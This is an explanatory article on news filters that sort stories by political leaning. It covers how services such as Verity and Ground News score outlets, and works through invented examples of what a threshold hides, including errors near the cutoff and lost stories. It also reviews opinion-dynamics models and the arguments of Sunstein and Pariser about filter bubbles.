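# Filtering news by political leaning: how thresholds narrow what readers see

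## How political-leaning filters for news work

A political-leaning filter is software that places news on a scale from left to right and uses that position to decide what a reader sees. Some news aggregators (sites that gather stories from many publishers onto one page) have such a scale. By 2026 the large social media platforms had also given users ways to see more or less political content, but most of these controls don't filter by leaning.

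A left-leaning American who is tired of conservative outlets might use a news app that rates every publisher from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and set it to hide everything above 3. Each rating is a *leaning score*, a figure or label, assigned by people or software, that places an article or outlet on the left-right scale. The 3 is her *threshold*, the point beyond which the filter acts. The filter hides everything rated 4 or 5, which for her is *opposing news*, or news that leans against her own politics.

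A reader's *exposure* is the news that appears on her screen, whether or not she opens or believes it. A filter changes exposure directly, but any effect on her clicks and beliefs depends on how she responds to what she sees.

She picked the threshold herself, so this is *reader-set filtering*. In *system-set filtering*, the platform makes the choice, using its own rules or the reader's past behaviour. The usual example is a *personalised feed*, a stream of items that software chooses and orders for one user. Critics worry that such feeds create a *filter bubble*. This is an *echo chamber* (a setting in which a person meets mostly views like their own) that automated selection produces, often without the person knowing. The woman with her threshold at 3 may end up in an echo chamber too, but she will know that her own choice led to it.

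### From collection to removal

Her app has four jobs. It collects articles, gives each one a score, compares the score with the threshold, and acts on the result.

A filter can only show stories from the publications its site draws on, whatever the setting. Verity, a nonprofit news site with a left-right slider, draws on about 5,000 publications, according to its *FAQs*. Ground News, a commercial aggregator, draws on more than 40,000, according to *The Business of Balance* (2025), a report in the Columbia Journalism Review.

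News filters use two kinds of scoring. With *outlet-level scoring*, every article inherits its publisher's score, so if a newspaper scores 5, its football results do too. With *article-level scoring*, people or software judge each article on its own text. Outlet-level scoring takes far less work, since 5,000 publishers need only 5,000 scores, which last for months, while article-level scoring requires judging every new story each day.

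For most articles, comparing the score with the threshold is simple arithmetic, but some outlets have no score. If the app cannot place a new local site on the scale, the rule "hide whatever is above 3" lets the site through, while "show only what is 3 or below" hides it along with every other unrated publisher. A reader would probably describe both rules in the same words and could not easily tell which one the app follows.

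The software then does one of three things. *Removal* hides the article, *ranking* moves it up or down the page, and *labelling* leaves it in place and attaches a tag such as "right". People tend to call all three "filters", but they affect exposure very differently. Labelling keeps every article available, while a low rank hides an article only from readers who stop before reaching it.

Social media feeds already use much the same steps. Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* describes how Threads, the company's text-based network, gathers posts from followed accounts and the wider public pool, collects signals about them, and then ranks them by how much value it predicts they will have for the user. The signals include how long the user looked at posts over the past week and how many they liked. Meta lists only some of the signals, and none of those listed is a left-right score. Adding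 one would let the feed filter posts by political leaning.

### Verity's sliders

Verity, a news site formerly called Improve the News, is the clearest working example because it publishes its method. The Improve the News Foundation, which started in October 2020 and grew out of an MIT research project under Max Tegmark, runs the site. Verity's staff use AI to help write short stories that separate the facts from the competing "narratives" about them. The site's Bias Split tool lets readers choose the political stance of the sources they see.

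The tool's scores come from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Verity tells the model that it is "a top-tier newspaper editor with deep knowledge of media bias" and asks it to rate a named outlet from 1, for the American political left, to 5, for the American right. The model is told to base its rating on the articles the outlet has actually published, and to answer "unknown" if it really doesn't know. The prompt contains little else, and no articles. Unless Verity's software supplies articles separately, the model is relying on what it absorbed about the outlet in training, which is closer to judging a newspaper by its reputation than by reading it.

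The scale is also based on US politics, so foreign outlets in Verity's pool, such as Al Jazeera and the Korea Herald, must be placed on the American political spectrum to get a score.

A second prompt scores *establishment* stance, where 5 means favourable to the US establishment and 1 means the opposite. Verity defines the establishment view as whatever all the big parties and powers agree on, and in practice judges a source by whether it normally accepts or challenges claims by governments and large corporations. The foundation says this axis emerged alongside the left-right one when it used machine learning to classify a million articles. A socialist magazine that attacks both major parties and a liberal national newspaper could both score 2 on the left-right scale but have very different establishment scores.

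Verity used to score individual articles by topic, average the scores for each topic, and feed the averages into a linear regression (a formula that predicts a number as a weighted sum of other numbers) to estimate the outlet's position. It switched to the prompt, a simpler method that rates the outlet as a whole, because the prompt had a lower mean absolute error (the average distance between a predicted score and a reference score). Staff also spot-check results at random against outside ratings, including those of AllSides, where they exist.

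The Improve the News Foundation's *Preferences* page, from 2025, describes six sliders: political stance, establishment stance, writing style (from provocative to nuanced), depth, shelf-life and recency. Verity ranks news by how well it matches all six settings combined. According to the page, readers who insist on the very latest news will get stories that match their other preferences somewhat less well.

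Ranking stories partly by leaning differs from filtering them with a threshold. Suppose a reader sets the political slider to 2, and the app subtracts one point from a story for each step between its outlet's score and the slider, plus one point for every eight hours of age. A day-old story from an outlet at 2 loses three points, all for age. An hour-old story from an outlet at 4 loses two points for leaning and an eighth of a point for age, so it ranks first. If the reader cares less about freshness and the app subtracts only one point per day, the day-old story ranks first. A hard threshold of 3 would remove the story from the outlet at 4 in both cases.

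Verity ranks stories, so opposing news moves down the page but doesn't disappear. The foundation suggests on its page that readers move the sliders now and then to see what the other side covers, and Verity objects on principle to anyone blocking news on a reader's behalf. Readers can ignore the suggestion, though, and a slider left at one end for a year will keep most opposing news well down the page.

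### Tools that label, and tools that count

The Ground News front page lists events, each with a red, white and blue bar showing how coverage divides among left, centre and right outlets. CJR looked at one from September 2025, on Florida ending vaccine mandates for schools, and found 69 source articles. Ground News classed the outlets behind 55 percent of them as centre (CNBC, for instance), 37 percent as left (the AP) and 5 percent as right (the New York Post). Readers can click through to any of the articles. Ground News also has a feed named Blindspot, which uses leaning scores to broaden rather than narrow what readers see, by collecting stories that one side has covered much more than the other.

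AllSides, which launched in 2012, works similarly, with human-written summaries that it divides into left, centre and right. It rates outlets using human reviewers and blind surveys, in which people judge news without knowing its source.

Ground News takes its leaning labels from AllSides, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media rather than scoring outlets itself. Media Bias/Fact Check places outlets on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. Ad Fontes began with panels of three analysts, one each from the left, the right and the centre, and later trained an AI model on their reviews. An AllSides executive told CJR that Ground News was using AllSides ratings without formal permission or payment. Verity also checks its own scores against AllSides, so a reader who switches between these services may still be relying on some of the same raters.

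The Media Bias Detector, from the Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, classifies individual articles. As Scheffler (2024) described it at its launch that June, the system collects the top publicly available stories from popular US news sites each day and passes them to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-4 sorts each story by topic, marks the tone of every sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and places the article on a spectrum from Democrat to Republican. Research assistants can review and correct the model's labels. Visitors choose publishers and topics from menus and compare them over a given period.

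Unlike an outlet score, that design shows what an outlet chooses to cover. Duncan Watts, who leads the lab, considers that choice a form of bias. A visitor can look up how many stories The New York Times ran on Joe Biden's age over six weeks and how many it ran on Donald Trump's. Those counts would be informative even if every article were neutral in tone.

According to their makers and press reports, none of these services deletes an article because of its leaning. Verity moves it down the page, Ground News and AllSides label it, and the Penn tool is for studying coverage and has no personal news feed. A browser extension is better suited to removing articles. It is a small add-on program that can alter any web page after it loads, without the publisher's cooperation. It can look up each link's web address in a list of outlet ratings, then either mark the headline with a colour or remove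 it. The code for the two is nearly identical. Because the address identifies the publisher and not the argument, such an extension scores articles by outlet.

### What the platforms offer

The social media controls change so often that any description needs a date on it.

In March 2026, X, formerly Twitter, began testing a topic filter on For You, its main recommended timeline. *X is testing a new feature that lets you customize topics*, a post on the technology site Roboin, lists nine topics that users could show or hide, including Politics, Sports, Crypto and "Iran Conflict". The test covered iPhone users in the US, Canada and 16 other countries, nearly all in the Middle East. In April, X added custom timelines, which use its AI model Grok to fill a separate tab with posts on one of more than 75 topics. At first, only paying subscribers on iPhones could use them. The same update, covered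 in MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users*, added a tool to "snooze" topics such as politics on For You for 24 hours.

X has tried more ambitious designs but not released them. In June Nikita Bier, then its head of product, posted a video of a prototype in which a user types a request to Grok and gets a percentage slider for each topic. A screenshot in *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* shows the request "More funny content, less politics". Bier said the company had built countless versions but was stuck on basic questions, such as whether toggles can express what people want from a feed, and whether, during an earthquake or a terrorist attack, X should overrule someone who has opted out of news and politics. Bier left the job in August, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Head of Product at X steps down*, and in October Elon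 Musk announced two further changes to how For You recommends posts.

Meta lets Instagram and Threads users set how much political content it recommends to them. The options are less, standard and more, and standard is the default. This replaced a 2024 policy of recommending political posts only to users who asked for them. In January 2025, Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all* quoted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, as saying the policy changed because it had proven "impractical to draw a red line" around political content. According to Meta's *User Control*, a March 2026 list of its controls, users can also hide suggested posts that contain particular words, snooze suggested posts for 30 days, or switch to a feed of followed accounts in reverse chronological order.

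The newer Meta controls take requests in ordinary language:

- Dear Algo, from February 2026, works through a public post on Threads. A user writes "Dear Algo" and then what they want more or less of, and the feed adjusts for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026).
- Your Algo, from June, does the same in private, for one, three or seven days, and began in five English-speaking countries. The Next Web's *Threads hits 500 million users, and adds a feed control* pointed out that because requests expire, Meta keeps the final say over the feed.
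- Facebook's version, Your Algorithm, gained a chatbot prompt in October. Users can add or remove topics in the main feed and in Reels, its short-video section, and the system responds immediately, as Hutchinson (2026) described in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*.

Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, goes furthest. It has long let users subscribe to feeds that anyone can build, but building one took programming skill. Attie, a separate app that Bluesky co-founder Jay Graber presented in March 2026, removes that obstacle. The user describes a feed in a sentence or two, and the app builds it using Anthropic's model Claude. The feed works in Bluesky and in any other app on the AT Protocol, the open system underneath Bluesky. At launch Attie was open by invitation only, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control*. By October it could also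 make small games, polls and websites. Researchers at Princeton have built a similar tool to study what happens when people design their own feeds from scratch.

### Hiding politics and hiding a side

If the woman who set her threshold at 3 used X's snooze button for politics, she would lose the conservative commentators and also the liberal ones she likes. She would still see sport, gaming and whatever else X doesn't class as political, from people of every persuasion. Her news app, by contrast, left her plenty of politics, nearly all of it from the centre and left. Because the app scored by outlet, it also removed the conservative papers' film reviews.

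Researchers use *selective news avoidance* to mean deliberately avoiding some or all news, sometimes or often, and *selective exposure* to mean the tendency to choose information that agrees with one's views. A topic control supports news avoidance, and a leaning threshold supports selective exposure. Evidence about one habit is of rather little use for understanding the other.

Topic controls and leaning filters also require different judgements from the software. A topic control has to determine whether a post is political, and Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* defines that category broadly, including posts that might relate to laws, elections or social topics. Mosseri's trouble with the red line and Bier's earthquake example both come from this question. A leaning filter can skip it by scoring whole outlets, but it has to classify each source by political side, which is a more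 contentious judgement for a company to make publicly. That may be part of why the X and Meta menus have a setting for politics but none for left or right.

Word lists don't get around this. A user who hides suggested posts containing a politician's name loses the admirers together with the critics.

Plain-language controls might let users filter news by political leaning, since a user can type any request into a text box, including "fewer posts from Republicans". The examples in Meta's Dear Algo announcement are about podcasts, basketball and a TV show the user hasn't caught up on, so they don't show how the system handles a partisan request. Attie's published examples, such as electronic music and people building software, are also nonpolitical. But an Attie feed contains only posts that fit its description. If a user asked for political news from conservative writers and the app complied,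 the feed would leave out everyone else, and the user would have no score or threshold to inspect. Claude would decide who counts as conservative, either directly or through the accounts and keywords it chose when it built the feed.

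## What a threshold removes from a reader's news

The posts left out by a typed request such as "fewer posts from Republicans" are hard to count. A numerical threshold is easier to check, because anyone who has the scores can work out its effect by hand. In an invented example, the left-leaning reader's app collects 100 articles one morning and hides everything above 3.

Ten of the articles score 1 (left), 30 score 2, 35 score 3, 17 score 4 and eight score 5 (right). The average is 2.83, slightly left of the midpoint. Her threshold hides the 25 articles that score 4 or 5, a quarter of the morning's news. The remaining 75 have an average of 2.33, half a point further left.

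However, the average is a poor measure of what she loses. If the app had hidden nothing and added 150 more articles scoring 2, the average would also have been 2.33, but she could still have found all 25 right-leaning articles. Changing the mix of articles can shift the average as much as filtering out one end of the scale, but only the filter makes opposing news unavailable.

The effect also depends on whether the app replaces the articles it removes. It might show her only the remaining 75, or it might keep collecting until the page is full again, which would take about 133 articles in all. The full page would hold 53 left-leaning articles instead of 40, and 47 from the centre instead of 35. She would have as much to read as before, so she would have less reason to notice that anything was missing.

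### Mistakes near the line

Suppose the scoring software gives seven articles a 4 when they belong at 3, and five articles a 3 when they belong at 4. The app now hides 27 articles instead of the original 25, because it misses five it should have hidden and hides seven it should have left alone. Those seven, 26 percent of the hidden articles, aren't right-leaning.

The software scored 88 of the 100 articles correctly. A company could honestly advertise that figure even though about one in four of the articles the software hid was hidden by mistake.

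Only mistakes that move an article across the threshold have this effect. If the software mixed up every 1 with every 2, it would score 40 articles wrongly, but the app would still hide the right 25. So a scorer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it filters unless the mistakes near the reader's threshold are also known.

A looser filter hides fewer articles, but a larger share of them may be hidden by mistake. The software misplaced seven of the 35 centre articles and five of the 25 right-leaning ones, a fifth of each group. If that rate holds and the reader relaxes her filter to hide only the 5s, the software will on average wrongly hide 3.4 of the 17 articles at 4 and miss 1.6 of the eight at 5. The app will then hide fewer than ten articles, about 35 percent of them by mistake. The share rises because the group just below the line is now about twice the size of the group above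 it, so the same error rate produces more wrongly hidden articles relative to correctly hidden ones. Filters aimed only at the far end of the scale will tend to have this problem, since there are usually fewer articles there.

The scoring errors so far ran in both directions and partly cancelled out, but a scorer's errors can also all run in one direction. If it gives every centre article a 4 instead of a 3, the same rule hides 60 articles, 35 of them from the centre. The reader then sees only left-leaning news, with an average of 1.75, although her setting is still 3. A scorer built around another country's idea of the political centre might well make this one-point error.

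She also sees only one of the two kinds of error. The five right-leaning articles that got through annoy her, and she can report them, but she never sees the seven centre articles that the filter hid. A company that tunes its filter on users' complaints would therefore hear mostly about articles it failed to hide, and would be inclined to hide more.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which articles really belong at 3. In *Media Bias Detector*, an account of the Penn tool's design, Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025) argue that an article's bias generally has no true value to measure against, and that readers who feel sure an article is slanted are often treating their own opinions as the truth. They therefore had people check whether the language model's labels were reasonable, instead of having them label the articles blind and comparing the results. A "mistake" in the example is best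 understood as a disagreement with some chosen group of human judges. Those judges probably disagree most about articles close to a line, where the filter depends most on their judgment.

### How whole stories disappear

If a threshold removes one article about a court ruling but leaves two others, the reader loses little. So it helps to count stories as well as articles.

If three of the morning's articles cover the same event, and the filter hides each independently with probability 0.25, there is a 58 percent chance that the reader loses at least one of them. The chance of losing all three, and so missing the story entirely, is only 1.6 percent (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25).

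When mostly right-leaning outlets have picked up a story, so that the chance of hiding each article is 0.8, a story with three articles disappears 51 percent of the time. With ten articles the chance falls to 11 percent, and with only one it rises to 80 percent.

These cases can produce the same overall rate of hiding. Imagine 1,000 stories with three articles each. If the filter hides each article independently with probability 0.25, about 16 stories lose all three articles. If the probability is 0.8 for articles in 100 of the stories and 0.19 for the rest, the filter still hides about a quarter of all articles, but about 57 stories disappear, and 51 of them are among the 100 that the right covered most. Ground News collects stories of this kind in its Blindspot feed. A reader who knows only that her filter hides 25 percent of articles can't tell which situation she is in.

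Treating the articles as independent is also a simplification, and it makes the loss look small. Editors watch each other, and outlets on one side often cover the same stories. In the extreme case, where the three articles are always hidden or shown together, a story with a hiding rate of 0.25 disappears a quarter of the time.

Some evidence suggests that coverage is lopsided. *Publishing patterns reflect political polarization in news media* (2021) compared articles from a cluster of left and centre outlets with articles from a right-leaning cluster, and found that 17 of 20 topics were significantly over-represented on one side or the other. Articles about science and research, healthcare, and the media itself were more common in the left and centre cluster. A conservative reader who hid that cluster would therefore lose a disproportionate amount of science and health news, which is probably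 not what most people intend when they filter out politics they dislike. But a topic can be significantly more common on one side and still be plentiful on the other, and each topic includes many stories. The finding therefore makes it likely that the stories a reader misses entirely cluster by subject, but it doesn't show how many there are.

Readers can also get a story but miss some of its events. Outlets choose which events to mention within a story, and *Crossing the Aisle* and *All Things Considered*, both from 2023, study that choice. *Crossing the Aisle* calls an event "partisan" if the outlet included it to help its own side or hurt the other, and "counter-partisan" if the outlet included it to soften that slant. Its dataset has 152 pairs of articles, each pair covering the same story from different ideological positions. More extreme outlets reported many more events that favoured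 their own side than events that didn't, while moderate outlets mixed the two more evenly.

If only outlets that score 4 or 5 mention that a bill's sponsor once voted the other way, the reader with her threshold at 3 will read about the bill but not learn about the vote. The centre articles she keeps will probably cover some of the events that the right thinks important, which makes up for part of the loss. But if the software had scored those articles as 4s, she would have lost them too.

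### Keeping only the centre

Someone who wants to avoid slant altogether might prefer a filter that shows only articles scoring 3. The remaining articles would average exactly 3, so by that measure the filter is more even-handed than hiding one side. But it would also hide 65 of the 100 articles, and a left-leaning reader would lose 40 from her own side and 25 from the other.

The table shows the results of each rule for the invented morning. The last column assumes that each story has three articles and that each article is hidden independently, with a probability equal to the share of articles the rule hides.

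| Rule | Articles hidden | Articles left | Average of those left | Chance that a story disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 100 | 2.83 | 0% |
| Hide 4 and 5, no mistakes | 25 | 75 | 2.33 | 1.6% |
| Hide 4 and 5, twelve mistakes | 27 | 73 | 2.38 | 2.0% |
| Hide 4 and 5, every centre article scored 4 | 60 | 40 | 1.75 | 22% |
| Show only 3, no mistakes | 65 | 35 | 3.00 | 27% |

By this measure, the centre-only filter with perfect scoring loses more stories than the one-sided filter with a badly skewed scorer.

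A filter that shows only centre articles can also make mistakes at two borders. If the software makes the same twelve mistakes at the left border as at the right, it scores seven more centre articles as left-leaning and five left-leaning articles as centre. The reader then sees 31 articles, and ten of them, almost a third, are not from the centre.

Even an article correctly scored as centre may not be neutral. According to *All Things Considered* (2023), many mainstream outlets avoid openly ideological language but may still bias readers through their choice of events, which makes their ideology hard to predict from the text. The paper's method compares several articles on the same story, because an omission is visible only next to an article that includes the missing event. A centre-only filter removes most of the articles a reader would need for that comparison.

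### Scoring by outlet or by article

So far each article had its own score, but the reader's own app scores by outlet.

Suppose two right-rated publishers supplied 30 of the 100 articles. Sixteen of these lean right, eleven are from the centre and three lean left. Another nine right-leaning articles came from publishers that score 3 or below. An outlet-level filter hides all 30 articles from the right-rated publishers, although 14 of them (47 percent) aren't right-leaning, and still shows the other nine right-leaning articles. This can happen even if both publishers deserve their ratings, since a rating describes a publisher's output as a whole.

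The numbers are invented, but the pattern has some support. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) used articles from Fox News, the New York Times and HuffPost that human annotators had labelled individually, and all three publishers had many centrist articles. Three publishers are too few to show how mixed the typical outlet is. According to the Media Bias Detector project's website, a publisher typically puts out hundreds of articles a day, and their lean varies with topic, author and other factors.

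Wang and colleagues suggest that a visitor to their tool might find that the Wall Street Journal's coverage looks roughly neutral overall but leans Republican on immigration and slightly Democratic on the environment and reproductive rights. An outlet-level filter set at 3 would let all of that coverage through. An article-level filter would let through the environmental coverage but hide some of the immigration coverage, so the reader would think the Journal is more liberal than it is. More precise scoring wrongly hides fewer articles, but it can also distort a reader's picture of the publisher.

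The two methods also make mistakes in different patterns. Article-level mistakes fall on different articles each day, so a publisher that loses a story on Monday may get one through on Tuesday. An outlet-level filter hides the same publishers every day until their ratings change. If a right-rated local paper is the only one to report a bridge closure, the outlet-level filter will hide the news, while an article-level filter would almost certainly show it because the story has little political content.

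*The Media Bias Detector*, another paper on the Penn tool, by Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, also measures coverage sentence by sentence. This finer scoring shows that a middle score on any scale is ambiguous. An article that quotes a fierce Republican and then a fierce Democrat and a dry report of a budget vote can both average out to 3, so a threshold would treat them the same.

### Lost headlines and lost reading

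Few people open 100 articles in a morning, so a count of hidden articles overstates the change in what anyone reads. Suppose the reader would open twelve without the filter: three scoring 1, five scoring 2, three scoring 3 and one scoring 4. The filter hides the one scoring 4, so the average score of what she reads falls from 2.17 to 2.00, a third of the shift in what the app shows her.

Another left-leaning reader might be curious about the other side and open articles from across the scale in proportion to how many there are. The same filter would remove three of the twelve articles he opens. The effect of a threshold on reading therefore depends heavily on the reader's habits, and people who want to hide opposing news were presumably opening the least of it. A study that recorded only clicks might correctly find that the filter barely changed what the woman read, while a study that recorded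 exposure would correctly find that it removed a quarter of the news she was shown.

Readers get information even from headlines they don't open. Wang and colleagues draw on agenda-setting theory, from communications research, which holds that the media influence what people think *about* more than what they think. A reader who scrolls past four headlines on border crossings still learns that conservatives are worried about the border this week. If a threshold hides those headlines, she may read as many articles as before but be more surprised by the next election.

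### Models of people who stop listening

Predicting how a change in exposure will affect opinion requires some account of how people respond to what they read. If a reader's views drifted towards the average of what she sees, the move from 2.83 to 2.33 would pull her half a point to the left. Some formal models of opinion assume this kind of averaging, and the claim that filtering splits a society into camps is often based on them.

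The best known is the *bounded-confidence* model, in which people pay attention only to opinions within a certain distance of their own. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, explored it with computer simulations. Each person $i$ has an opinion $x_i(t)$, a number that can change from one round $t$ to the next. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with the plain average of all opinions no further than $\varepsilon$ from it, their own included:

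$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t), \qquad N_i(t) = \{\,j : |x_i(t)-x_j(t)| \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Here $N_i(t)$ is the group of people close enough for person $i$ to take seriously, and $|N_i(t)|$ is the number of people in it.

Suppose four people hold opinions of 0, 1, 3 and 4, and each hears only people whose opinions are within 1 of their own. The people at 0 and 1 hear each other, so both move to their average, 0.5. The people at 3 and 4 both move to 3.5. The two pairs are now 3 points apart, too far to hear each other, so no one's opinion changes again.

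If the distance is set at 2, the people at 1 and 3 can hear each other. After one round the opinions are 0.5, 1.33, 2.67 and 3.5, and after four rounds everyone is at 2. The people who started at 0 and 4 could not hear each other until the end, but the two in the middle brought them together. In this model, people who listen to both sides do a great deal to bring others into agreement, and a filter that removes them does more harm than its size would suggest.

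Hegselmann and Krause ran the same process with 625 random opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. With a distance of 0.01, 38 opinions remained. With 0.15 people ended in two camps, and with 0.25 they reached a consensus. The two camps form because people at the extremes have neighbours on one side only and so move inwards. They bunch up, and the bunches pull in people from the thinner areas nearby, including some from the middle. Eventually a gap opens that is wider than the set distance, and in the model such a gap never closes.

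They also tried unequal distances, which is closer to a one-sided filter. If everyone listens further in one direction than the other, the average opinion moves in the favoured direction, and it moves furthest when people have very little confidence in the other side. Suppose each of the four people listens to opinions up to 3 points to their left but only 1 point to their right. After three rounds they all agree, but at 0.96 rather than 2, because the people on the right listened to those on the left well before anyone on the left listened to them.

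The model resembles a news filter only loosely. In the model, a person's range moves with their opinion. Someone at 2 with a reach of 1 hears everything from 1 to 3, and if she drifts to 1.5 she stops hearing the 3s, which pushes her further from them. The threshold in the news app stays at 3 until she changes it, so she goes on seeing centre articles however far left she moves. Consensus in the model also depends on people influencing each other, whereas newspapers don't move towards a reader because she has read them.

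Hegselmann, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, corrects its results in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (2023). He writes that the original analysis suggested smooth changes as the distance grows, but the changes are actually "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". A population that reaches consensus at one distance can break apart at a larger one. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions a case Hegselmann found in which a slightly larger distance turns one consensus into five clusters. Hegselmann also shows that, for any given set of starting opinions, only a finite number of distances make any difference. With the four people, distances of 1 and 1.9 give the same result, and the result changes abruptly at 2. So even within the model, opening a filter a little won't necessarily bring people a little closer together.

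In 2019 Daniel Geschke, Jan Lorenz and Peter Holtz published a model that resembles news more closely. They called it the *triple-filter bubble* because it combines filtering by the individual, their social circle and technology. Simulated people and items of information each have a position in a space of attitudes. A person is more likely to accept an item that is closer to their own position, and remembers a limited number of items. Their position is the average position of the items they remember. Friends can pass items on, and a recommender system can choose items close to the person's views.

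They compared twelve scenarios. Echo chambers formed even with no social or technological filter, when everyone received the same items from central channels, because people accepted only what suited them. Adding friends and recommenders made the chambers more distinct and less connected. On this account, the reader's threshold is a technological filter applied before her own habit of ignoring opposing news. If she would have ignored the same articles anyway, the threshold changes little, as with the woman who would have opened only one right-leaning article out of twelve.

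The simulations assume the individual filter that produces these chambers, so they can't be evidence that real people filter information this way. They can show that selective acceptance would be enough to split a population if people did. They also assume that a political opinion is a position in a simple space and that people's views follow the average of what they take in. Neither model has readers remember why they disagreed with something or become more hostile when they meet views they disagree with, and neither includes events such as elections and wars.

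Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, checked whether models of this family can predict real opinion. They took four, including Hegselmann and Krause's and one whose rules came from experiments, and applied them to the European Social Survey, which has questioned people in dozens of countries roughly every two years since 2002. They tuned each model on the earlier rounds and then used one round to predict the next. To judge the results they measured how much better each model did than a simple guess that nothing would change:

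$$V = 1 - \frac{\text{the model's prediction error}}{\text{the error of the "no change" guess}}$$

A perfect model would score 1, and a model no better than the guess would score 0.

They first tested the method on artificial data. It recovered the behaviour of Hegselmann and Krause's model well from data that model had produced, even with some random noise added. Then they tried six survey questions on which opinion had moved noticeably, including British attitudes to immigration and Finnish satisfaction with democracy. The scores clustered around zero, and no model consistently beat the guess. Tuning had given most of the models values that stop people from influencing each other at all, which in Hegselmann and Krause's model means a confidence distance close to zero.

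That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a model to forecast how news filters will affect a country. The test also has limits. The survey interviews different people in each round, so it tracks changes in whole populations but not in individuals. The scoring method favours models that give nearly the same result on every run, which counted against the two most random models. The triple-filter model was not one of the four tested.

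## Three views on letting readers exclude news by leaning

Most people who argue about whether readers should have political filters start from what they think a free reader, or a democracy, needs. Models that can't beat a guess of "no change" won't settle that argument. Some say that excluding news by leaning harms the reader and everyone else in her country. Others say it's her decision. A number of scholars think both camps are worrying about something few people want to do.

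### The Daily Me

In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, a technology specialist at MIT, predicted the "Daily Me", a news package in which the reader would choose every component in advance. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, has warned about this since 2001. In *#Republic* (2018), he calls it both a promise and a threat, and dwells on the threat because so many people see only the promise. One of his imagined readers, who could be the woman with the news app, is left of centre and wants stories on climate change, equality and labour unions that fit what she already thinks.

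In his view, a democracy needs more from its media than an absence of censorship. People should come across things they would not have chosen in advance, and most citizens should have many experiences in common. A reader can't choose the surprises herself, because she doesn't know beforehand which irritating article she'll be glad to have read. He considers common experiences, such as the Olympics or *Star Wars*, a kind of social glue, and thinks a diverse society without them will struggle with even mundane problems.

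Partisan newspapers are much older than the internet, but in an essay that appeared as Arthur's *Divided we fell* (2007), he replies that even a paper with known politics prints plenty that no particular Daily Me would include. The reader's power "to fence in and to fence out" has grown. By that standard, a threshold of 3 excludes fairly little. The woman still gets whatever left and centre outlets print on any subject, including what Republicans did that day. She loses right-wing outlets' own accounts of it and the stories that only they picked up.

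Sunstein also expects the filter to change the reader's opinions through *group polarisation*, in which people who talk mainly with the like-minded end up with more extreme versions of the views they already held. In an essay that Facebook published in January 2018, Sunstein (2018) describes an experiment he and some colleagues ran in Colorado with about sixty people. They formed groups of about six, each drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs, and asked them to discuss same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty. After fifteen minutes, members of almost every group gave more extreme answers, even when they answered anonymously. He thinks the same thing happens on social media every minute of every day.

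The result is vivid, but it comes from group discussion. The participants sat with about five neighbours and tried to reach a public verdict, whereas a woman reading filtered news at breakfast has no group to please. The comparison is closer if she then spends the evening with friends who use the same setting.

His other argument is about her freedom, and it would apply even if her views never changed. In *A prison of our own design*, Sunstein (2017) argues that freedom to choose is very important but not enough, because people also need conditions in which they can widen their horizons, learn what is true and form their preferences freely in the first place. He says people who sort themselves among the like-minded have options but live in "a prison of their own design". This is his reply to the objection that people who like to spend their time with Mozart, football or climate change deniers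 should be free to do so.

That argument applies to some readers better than others. Someone who sets a threshold at age nineteen, before she has read a conservative paper, may well be closing off a preference she never had the chance to form. But a reader who gives up the conservative press after thirty years has formed his preference about as freely as anyone does, and it's hard to see why he should still have to come across conservative articles by chance.

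Sunstein doesn't want the government to force anything on either of them. He wants designers to build an "architecture of serendipity", so that people often run into views they didn't select. He likes an app called Read Across the Aisle, whose political slider, unlike Verity's, moves by itself. It drifts towards blue or red according to what the reader has been reading, to warn her that she is settling into an echo chamber.

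### Filters that people forget

Eli Pariser, the activist who popularised the term "filter bubble", worries less about what readers choose than about what companies choose for them. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his book in Outlook Business, he lists three ways he thinks the bubble differs from older media. You are alone in it, since nobody else gets quite the same selection. You can't see it, because Google doesn't tell you who it thinks you are. And you never decided to enter it, whereas a person who turns on Fox News or reads *The Nation* can guess how the editors' politics shape the coverage.

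Little of this applies to the woman's threshold. She chose it, she knows which way it filters, and thousands of other people may have the same setting. Pariser, in *The Filter Bubble*, asks companies for something much like it, the ability to "shape and adjust our own filters". He told the New Statesman that he liked Twitter, as it then worked, because it made few decisions for him and he could follow conservatives as well as liberals. So people who cite the filter bubble as a reason to deny readers a slider are using his argument against one of his own remedies. He does attach the condition that citizens develop "filter literacy" and sometimes demand news that makes them uncomfortable.

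Part of his complaint applies here too, because the woman knows where her threshold is but not which stories it excludes on a given day.

Ivan Dylko, a communication researcher, argues in University at Buffalo's *UB researcher develops model to show effects of personalizing online information* (2015) that people have always avoided views they dislike, but they used to have to keep making the effort. A reader in a town with two newspapers might still look at the rival paper, and renewing a subscription meant posting a form. (Subscriptions now tend to renew automatically, which weakens the contrast.) Online, software includes and excludes information automatically and consistently, sometimes without the user's knowledge.

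Her threshold hid 25 articles on the invented morning. If every morning were like it, one tap would remove about 9,000 articles in a year. A man who can't stand the rival paper sees its front page at the newsstand every day and has to decide again to skip it. She decided once, perhaps in the last angry fortnight of an election campaign, and sees no reminder of the rule because hidden articles leave no gap on the screen. The rule keeps working long after she has forgotten it, though her opinions and the outlets may change in that time.

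strategy+business' *It’s all Cass Sunstein’s default* describes Sunstein's interest in defaults, the cues that shape people's decisions without their noticing. A forgotten threshold behaves much like a default, except that the person it steers is the one who set it.

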